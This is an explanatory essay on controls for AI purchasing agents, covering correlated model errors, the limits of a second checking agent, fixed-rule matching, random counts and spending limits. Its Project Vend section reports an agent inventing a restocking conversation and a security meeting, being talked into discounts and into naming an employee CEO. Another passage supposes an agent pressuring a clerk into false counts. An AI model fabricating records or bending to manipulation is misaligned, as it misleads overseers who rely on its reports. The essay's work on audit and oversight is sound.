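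A company can estimate part of the cost of letting an agent confirm deliveries from dispatch notices by first comparing last year's notices with its clerks' counts. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 deliveries were short by an average of $500, although the notices listed the full quantity. An agent that relied on the notices would have let suppliers collect up to $100,000 for goods that never arrived. Losses could be higher after the change, because suppliers knew last year that somebody was counting.

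## Ways to restore an independent check on an AI agent

The company in the last example paid for ten missing monitors because its agent wrote the receipt record from the supplier's own notice. Hiring a receiving clerk again would fix this, but the company would lose some of the labor savings it expected from the agent. The most obvious cheaper way to restore part of the check is to add a second agent.

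### Do two agents make the same mistakes?

If one agent orders the monitors and another, with its own account, confirms the delivery, the benefit depends on how often both get the same delivery wrong, as with two clerks checking invoices. Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs safer by having different people write separate versions and letting the versions vote on each answer.

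In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed together so often that they rejected the assumption of independence "at the 99% confidence level", in a passage Ganssle quotes on his engineering blog. Different programmers tended to make mistakes in the same difficult geometry. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they said they had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures, so extra versions could still be worth having.

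*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced programs that passed a preliminary test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of possible groups never failed.

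Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

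If a second purchasing agent's count differed from the first's, the company would usually hold the invoice, so the check fails when both agents give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models do this on multiple-choice questions when both are wrong. In one set of results, from 71 models, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set, from 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

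Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. A company that buys its two agents from different suppliers therefore can't assume that the agents will make different mistakes.

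AI models also tend to approve answers from models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). The bias persisted after they allowed for differences in accuracy. They also found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

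Both studies used older models, but more recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority often outvoted the correct answer.

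Better ways of combining the models' answers can help. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that three AI judges did better when models that depended on each other counted for less than in a simple majority vote. But *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports that adding more models eventually stops helping, because some questions are hard for all of them.

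In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If two purchasing agents each missed 10% of false receipts and their misses were that strongly correlated, 7.9% would still get past both. That figure probably overstates the problem, because part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measured it. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have identical errors, even if they reasoned completely differently.

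*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test closer to checking a purchase. AI reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this material. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model, GPT-5.4, found 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone found, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song could not verify some records of the same-model reviews.

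A second model is therefore likely to catch some errors that the first one misses, especially if it is a strong model from another company. But a good enough model could have worked out the right answer in most of these tests. In the monitor purchase, the dispatch notice lists 100 monitors, and no model can tell from it that the supplier packed only 90.

### Two accounts, one actor

A scan for incompatible duties would treat the two agents as separate because each has its own account. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that organizational separation no longer shows that two checks are independent, since two organizations with different staff and budgets may use the same AI model. The paper lists what two AI systems can share, including their training data, base model, vendor, tools and instructions. In purchasing, they may also share a human operator.

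| What the agents share | How both could record 100 monitors when 90 arrived |
|---|---|
| Base model | Both misread an unusual delivery note in the same way |
| Vendor | An update makes both accept weaker evidence |
| Tools and information | Both search one mailbox and find only the supplier's notice |
| Operator | An employee tells both to trust emails from her accomplice |
| Messages | The ordering agent tells the receiving agent that the delivery is complete |

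Buying the second agent from another vendor helps with some of these problems, but not if both agents read the same mailbox or take instructions from the same employee. The company gains more independence by having different people operate the agents, preventing each agent from reading the other's messages, and giving them different sources of information about the delivery.

Ghanem also proposes measuring a checker's independence by dividing its miss rate on the first system's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the second agent misses 5% of the false receipts that an auditor plants but 20% of those the first agent writes, the ratio is 4, which means that the two tend to fail together. To calculate the ratio, the company needs to know which of the first agent's receipts were false, so somebody still has to count a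 sample of deliveries.

### The shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an AI agent ran a small self-checkout shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up the shop with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The agent, called Claudius, decided what to stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages.

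During the first phase, in early 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and sold snacks and drinks. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others ordered them too, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items". It often quoted prices without researching them, so it sold many cubes at a loss.

Claudius also handed out discount codes and gave some goods away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were almost its only customers. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

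Andon Labs employees came to the office to restock the shop when Claudius asked, and Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing. On March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. A real employee there pointed out that no such person existed. The next day, Anthropic found that Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic security staff that had never happened.

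These inventions matter more to a purchasing department than the unwise discounts do. An agent that invents a conversation about restocking could also invent a delivery and enter it as a receipt. The Andon Labs employee could correct Claudius because they knew who worked there and didn't have to rely on the agent's notes.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave it a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and inventory records that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager, which set sales targets and decided on requests to give customers special treatment.

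Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash, the shop's manager, refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole price of a sale. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money in spite of Cash.

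Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

The manager's authority was also easy to undermine. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir, a real employee, had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to put Cash back in charge. In purchasing, a supplier could try to convince an ordering agent that the receiving agent had approved a delivery.

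Anthropic considered mandatory procedures among its most effective changes. For example, it instructed Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices usually went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, sold custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls, and Anthropic credits Clothius's success partly to a clear division of work with Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart showing that the business lost heavily in April and May 2025 and made steady weekly profits from October.

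Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and customers had grown tired of asking for discounts, so it's unclear how much the procedures contributed to the profits. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, the reporters found new ways to get things for free. The case for procedures therefore relies mainly on Anthropic's judgment, but the manager's approvals clearly show that a second agent can have the power to refuse and rarely use it.

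In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius still could not make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase, and people delivered the goods and put them on the shelves. The project therefore did not test whether an agent could safely confirm its own deliveries.

### Leaving the match to fixed rules

Anthropic's procedures were instructions to a model, which may not follow them every time. A company can make the three-way match stricter by having ordinary software apply the same tests to every invoice. The agent can still gather the records, find a missing order number, ask the supplier for a corrected invoice and send exceptions to the right employee, but it can't decide that $210 is close enough to $200.

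The 2026 guidance from COSO recommends asking whether a task needs generative AI at all, because fixed automation is sometimes more reliable. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for managing investments, says that if 21 agents use the same language model, their apparently separate judgments may be "a single hidden bet". Calculations that don't use the model can't share its errors, which is another reason to use fixed rules.

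This restores a comparison that the agent can't influence and an auditor can repeat, but employees have to maintain the rules and handle the invoices that don't fit them. For example, a supplier might bill for "one pallet" while the order lists 100 monitors. An agent could suggest that the two match, but an employee would have to confirm it.

The agent can still enter a number incorrectly before the match starts. If it reads an invoice for 100 monitors as one for 10, multiplying quantity by price would show the mistake, since 10 × $204 is $2,040 and the invoice total is $20,400. COSO also recommends human review when software has low confidence in a number it has read. The agent doesn't need to read the invoice if the supplier sends it electronically, straight to the matching software.

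In the monitor purchase, though, fixed rules would still have released the payment, because the receipt record itself was false.

### A receipt record the agent can't write

The company can prevent the false receipt by removing the agent's permission to post receipts. Depending on the purchase, the record then comes from a dock scan, the employee who requested the goods or the carrier's system. The agent can still read the record and follow up with the supplier about anything missing.

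The restriction has to cover more than creating a receipt. The agent shouldn't be able to:

- correct or reverse a receipt that someone else entered
- tell another agent to post a receipt
- turn on automatic receipts or switch the order to two-way matching
- change an approved order to fit the invoice

The agent may still influence the clerk who counts the goods. If only 90 of 100 units arrive and the agent sends her a reminder every hour until the order is complete, she may eventually enter 100 to stop the messages. The company can limit the number of reminders and leave the expected quantity out of them. It should also let her close her task by reporting a shortage, so that an honest count takes no more effort than a false one.

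A company can compare the labor cost of counting deliveries with the losses that counting prevents. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 2% of 10,000 deliveries are short by an average of $500, for a total of $100,000. If each count takes five minutes, counting every delivery takes about 833 hours, or $25,000 at $30 an hour. The counts are worth the cost if they prevent more than a quarter of the loss. If the average shortage were $50, the total loss would be $10,000, and the company would do better to count only its more valuable deliveries.

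### Surprise counts

A company that lets the agent post some receipts can still check a random sample. An employee who had no part in the order picks receipts, finds the goods and counts them. If a share f of all receipts is false, the probability that n counts will find at least one is:

Probability of finding a false receipt = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2% of receipts are false, each count has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 100 counts all find nothing wrong is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of finding at least one false receipt is about 87%.

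| Share of receipts that are false | 50 counts | 100 counts | 300 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If 2% of receipts are false, the company needs 149 counts to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If it makes 100 counts and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of its receipts are false. With 10,000 receipts a year, nearly 300 could still be false.

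The formula holds only if counting the goods for a false receipt always exposes it. If half of the missing goods are things like printer paper, which the office could plausibly have used already, the counts can detect only half of the false receipts. If 2% of receipts are false, the chance of finding at least one in 100 counts then falls from 87% to 63%. Counting soon after delivery reduces this problem.

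The sample also has to be random and secret. If the agent can read the list of upcoming counts, anyone who can see its messages may learn which deliveries are safe to falsify. The company can draw the sample after the receipts are final, in a system that neither the agent nor its operator can open.

Random counts can reveal a widespread problem but will probably miss a single large theft. If one receipt in 10,000 is false, 100 random counts have a 1% chance of finding it, even if it is for $200,000 of servers. The company should count every expensive delivery and sample the rest.

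Finding a false receipt also doesn't recover the money lost on the others. If 200 receipts out of 10,000 are false, 100 counts will find two on average. Those two are useful mainly as a warning. The company can check what evidence the agent used for them, search for other receipts based on the same kind of evidence, and stop the agent from relying on it.

### Limiting the loss

COSO warns that generative AI can spread errors as easily as efficiency, and recommends controls that keep small errors from growing. In purchasing, a company can limit how much an agent may spend before a person has checked a delivery.

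Suppose the agent can both order and confirm goods worth up to $1,000. It couldn't complete the $20,000 monitor order alone, but it could split that order into 20 orders for five monitors each. The company also needs a limit on the total value of such orders, both for each supplier and for all suppliers together. If that limit is $5,000 a month for one supplier, and an employee counts the goods every three months, the supplier can collect at most $15,000 for missing goods between counts.

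The payment system has to enforce these limits. If they exist only in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread them or someone may talk it into an exception, as Claudius's customers did with discounts. The limits should also apply to the combined spending of all the company's agents, or two agents could each spend the full amount with the same supplier.

The company can also delay payment to new suppliers, for example by holding each approved invoice for 30 days. If a supplier is invented, this gives the employee who requested the goods time to notice that they haven't arrived before the company pays. The same delay makes sense when an established supplier changes its bank details, since the new account may belong to a thief.

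Delaying payment also costs money. If the monitor supplier offers 2% off for payment within ten days, waiting a month costs the company $360 on an $18,000 bill. Some small suppliers may refuse to wait or may raise their prices. The delay also achieves little if nobody checks that the goods arrived, so the company could pay as soon as an employee confirms the delivery, which would reward honest suppliers.

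Neither measure stops a dishonest supplier that is willing to wait. It can deliver several small orders until it no longer counts as new, then bill for goods it never sends. But the spending limit still restricts how much it can take, which makes the months of preparation less worthwhile.

### COSO's advice and the error studies

COSO's guidance starts from the fact that generative AI can be confidently wrong, so companies should treat its output as a claim that needs evidence. When an agent records that 100 monitors arrived, the company should look for evidence of the delivery other than the agent's own explanation.

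COSO's guidance distinguishes between relying on AI and using it for help. If the agent matches the records and a manager approves the result based only on the agent's output, the company is relying on AI. If an employee repeats the match herself, for all invoices or a sample, the company is not relying on AI in this sense. Repeating the match catches errors in the agent's comparison, but she also has to check the goods to catch a false receipt.

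COSO also recommends that the people who configure an AI system not approve its output, and that more than one person approve changes to important settings. In the earlier example, a dishonest buyer told the agent to treat an accomplice's emails as proof of delivery. Under COSO's recommendations, a second employee would have to approve that instruction, so the buyer would again need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

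The error studies raise more doubts about another COSO suggestion, comparing the outputs of independent AI models. Models from different developers often share mistakes, so a company can't assume that any two are independent. For example, if both agents trust suppliers' dispatch notices, neither will catch a receipt based on a false notice.

The comparison is still useful when the models disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong and an employee can find out which. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right. COSO allows companies to compare the AI's output with a fixed calculation instead, which is better for checking the arithmetic of the match because the calculation doesn't share the models' tendencies toward particular errors.

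COSO describes these methods as emerging industry practice but doesn't report how many errors they catch or how much money they save. The case for them therefore depends on their logic and on evidence from elsewhere.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

Several of these checks end with a person approving or rejecting what an agent has done. COSO calls for more human review where the risk is greater, but it also lists automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, among the main risks. It gives no figures for how common this bias is.

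Evidence from fields other than delivery approval is mixed. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had adopted language models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, and found no clear effect. But many of those forecasters were experienced, and the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

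The job gives reviewers good reasons to approve quickly. A clerk who has to review 400 receipts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to walk to the stockroom. If 98% of the receipts are correct, she can approve everything without looking and still be right 98% of the time, and her manager would see a fast worker who makes few errors.

The clerk should enter her own count before the screen shows the agent's number. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's conclusion before forming her own view is no longer independent of it.

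COSO suggests tracking how often reviewers override an AI system. A very low rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean the agent is accurate or that nobody is checking. The company can find out which by planting some false receipts and canceling them before payment. If the reviewer approves most of them, giving her time to count the goods and fewer receipts to review will probably help more than adding another approval.
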